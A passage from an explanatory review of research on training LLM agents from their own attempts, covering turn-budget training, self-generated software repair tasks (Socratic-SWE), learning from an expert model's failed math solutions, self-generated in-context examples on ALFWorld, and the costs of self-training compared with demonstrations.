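| Function calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

When the agent had few turns, GRPO's advantage disappeared or reversed. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, varies the turn limit at random during training and tells the agent how many turns it has left, so the agent sometimes has to get things right early. This removed the weakness under tight limits without lowering scores under the full limit. More turns do not help when a mistake cannot be undone, as with a payment or a deleted database, so an agent trained by ordinary GRPO could be a worse choice for such tasks than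 its overall score suggests.

### New tasks from old attempts

Self-training on a fixed set of tasks eventually runs out of useful problems. *Socratic-SWE*, by Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), describes a way to write new ones from the agent's own record. The agent is Qwen3.5-9B, and each round has four stages:

1. A larger model reads the agent's successful and failed trajectories and writes short descriptions of recurring mistakes and of repairs that worked.
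2. The agent's model, acting as a task writer, uses one of these descriptions to construct a repair task in a real repository, together with tests.
3. A program runs the task and accepts it only if the tests are stable, they tell broken code from repaired code, and a valid repair exists.
4. The agent trains on the accepted tasks by a variant of GRPO that also gives credit for partial repairs.

A task can pass these checks and still be useless for training. The task writer's reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between two gradients, one computed from the agent's attempts at the new task and the other from its attempts at a trusted set of existing tasks. The reward is high when training on the new task would change the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on the trusted ones.

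Xiao and colleagues compared this with other methods in which models generate their own tasks, using 12,000 tasks per round for each. The untrained agent resolved 42.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Source of tasks or rewards | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Majority vote decides which attempts are right | 43.2 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Socratic-Zero | A 397-billion-parameter teacher guides the task writer | 45.2 | 46.4 | 45.8 |
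| SSR | The model plants bugs, and tests check the repairs | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Socratic-SWE | Tasks based on the agent's past attempts, checked by tests | 46.2 | 48.4 | 50.4 |

Socratic-SWE reached 46.2% after three rounds without the descriptions of past mistakes and repairs, and 48.0% with hand-written ones. When the agent's own model wrote them, the score was 49.8%, almost as high as with the larger model, so the gain depends little on the larger model. The gain also carried over to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, where the score rose from 10.1% to 14.6%.

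Improvement then slowed, with the agent reaching 51.6% in the fourth round and 52.0% in the fifth. Xiao and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the fixed pool of repositories, which leaves fewer new weaknesses to expose. Their experiments show that an agent can improve a good deal without demonstrations of the tasks, but do not compare this with what the same effort would have achieved with demonstrations.

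### Whose failures teach more

The lessons in Socratic-SWE came from the agent's own failures. *ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert's failures to train a model on mathematics. The training data includes 69,000 wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which trainers would normally throw away. During online training, the model receives a problem with one of these solutions and has to find the errors and solve the problem correctly. At first, half the attempts in each group include a failed solution, but this share falls to zero so that the model learns to solve problems without one.

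Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.0% over six mathematics tests after GRPO training on its own attempts. Adding failed attempts by the expert model, R1, raised the average to 42.4%. SFT on a similar number of R1's correct solutions gave 36.4%, so in this case training on the model's own attempts did about as well as imitating the expert.

Bi and colleagues also measured how including a failed solution in the prompt changed accuracy on the same problem. Failures by R1 helped most, the model's own failures helped only a little, and those of a weaker model lowered accuracy. R1's failures may have helped most because they stayed correct for longer before the error, according to scores from a model that rates individual steps. Both the correct opening steps and the error contributed to the benefit. Showing only the wrong answer, or the steps in random order, led to lower accuracy than showing no failed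 solution.

The early part of an expert's failed attempt can therefore still serve as a demonstration, but the model has to find where it stops being reliable. Slinko and colleagues' software agent also learned a good deal from a stronger model's failed attempts. When Bi and colleagues gave their model R1's correct solutions during training instead, accuracy rose early and later collapsed, perhaps because the model had less to work out for itself. Their experiments involved single responses, and the start of an agent's failed trajectory may be less useful, especially if its first search went wrong.

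### Own successes as examples in the prompt

An agent can also reuse its successes without training. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) stored GPT-4o-mini's successful trajectories in a database that started with a few human examples. At each step, the agent retrieved the passages most similar to its current situation and read them before acting.

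On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 73% to 84% after the first 100 training tasks and to 89% after 3,500. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, with the database unchanged, gave 88%. The gains were smaller on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements (55% to 64%), and on database queries (75% to 79%).

Some successful trajectories made the agent worse when it read them, because they contained bad decisions that happened not to matter. To find these, Sarukkai and colleagues tracked how often the agent succeeded on tasks for which it had retrieved a given trajectory. For each training task, they kept only the solution with the best record. Comparing solutions to the same task made it less likely that a trajectory would be kept merely because the agent had retrieved it for easy tasks. They also ran five databases in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best.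 Together, these steps raised the success rate on ALFWorld to 93%.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the selected trajectories, which allows a direct comparison between imitating successes and having the agent read them as examples. Fine-tuning gained 23 points on ALFWorld and 19 on Wordcraft, while reading the examples gained 20 and 14. On database queries, fine-tuning gained 4 points and reading gained 7. These results are close enough that practical matters may decide between the two methods. A trainer can delete a bad example from a database at once, but has to train a model again to remove what it learned from that example. However, the agent has to read the examples at every step, whereas fine-tuning, as Ren and colleagues put it in their survey, spreads the benefit across many tasks.

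### Costs and conditions

Collecting an agent's own successes means paying for its failures too. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each success costs $c/p$ on average. The SWE-Gym agent needed about 17 attempts per success. A teacher that solved 30% of the same tasks would need about 3.3, so the agent's successes would be cheaper only if each teacher attempt cost more than five times as much as each agent attempt. The agent's successes become cheaper as it improves, which is a reason to begin with demonstrations and train on the agent's own attempts later.

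Self-training can work even when an agent rarely succeeds. Golubev and colleagues' untrained agent succeeded in about 9% of its attempts, not much more often than the SWE-Gym agent, yet RFT nearly doubled its score. They collected seven times as many successes as SWE-Gym did, and their agent had not been trained on demonstrations, so it had no gains from them to lose. Training on an agent's own successes can help a model that has not yet learned to use its tools, but may not help one that has already learned this from a better teacher.

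Training on an agent's own attempts also requires some source of correction. In the software experiments with self-written tasks, the method that judged attempts by majority vote ended with worse performance than it started with, while the methods that ran tests improved. Early experience needs no verifier because the expert's actions provide the correction. In an environment with neither reliable tests nor an expert, the agent can still learn to predict the results of its actions, but it has no signal for which results to aim for.

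An agent can learn the most from demonstrations when the expert is far better than it is, as GPT-4 was in Dou and colleagues' experiments. It can learn less as it approaches the expert's level, and developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to copy. They can still pay people for demonstrations, but people are slow and may not be better at the task.

Variety in tasks and repositories matters more for long training runs than for short ones. With 491 trajectories or fewer, Pan and colleagues saw no sign that SWE-Gym had too few tasks or repositories, and they expected more sampling to help. After tens of thousands of generated tasks, Socratic-SWE was running out of weaknesses to find in its repositories. A trainer choosing between sampling more attempts at old tasks and adding new tasks with tests should therefore check how many of the old ones still produce both successes and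 failures.

None of these studies compared agents trained on their own attempts with agents trained on demonstrations at equal spending. Early experience comes closest, by showing how many demonstrations an agent's own actions can replace in two simulated environments. A direct test would start from one model trained on demonstrations, train it further on more demonstrations in half the runs and on its own attempts in the other half, and count the costs of human work, sampling and verification for both.
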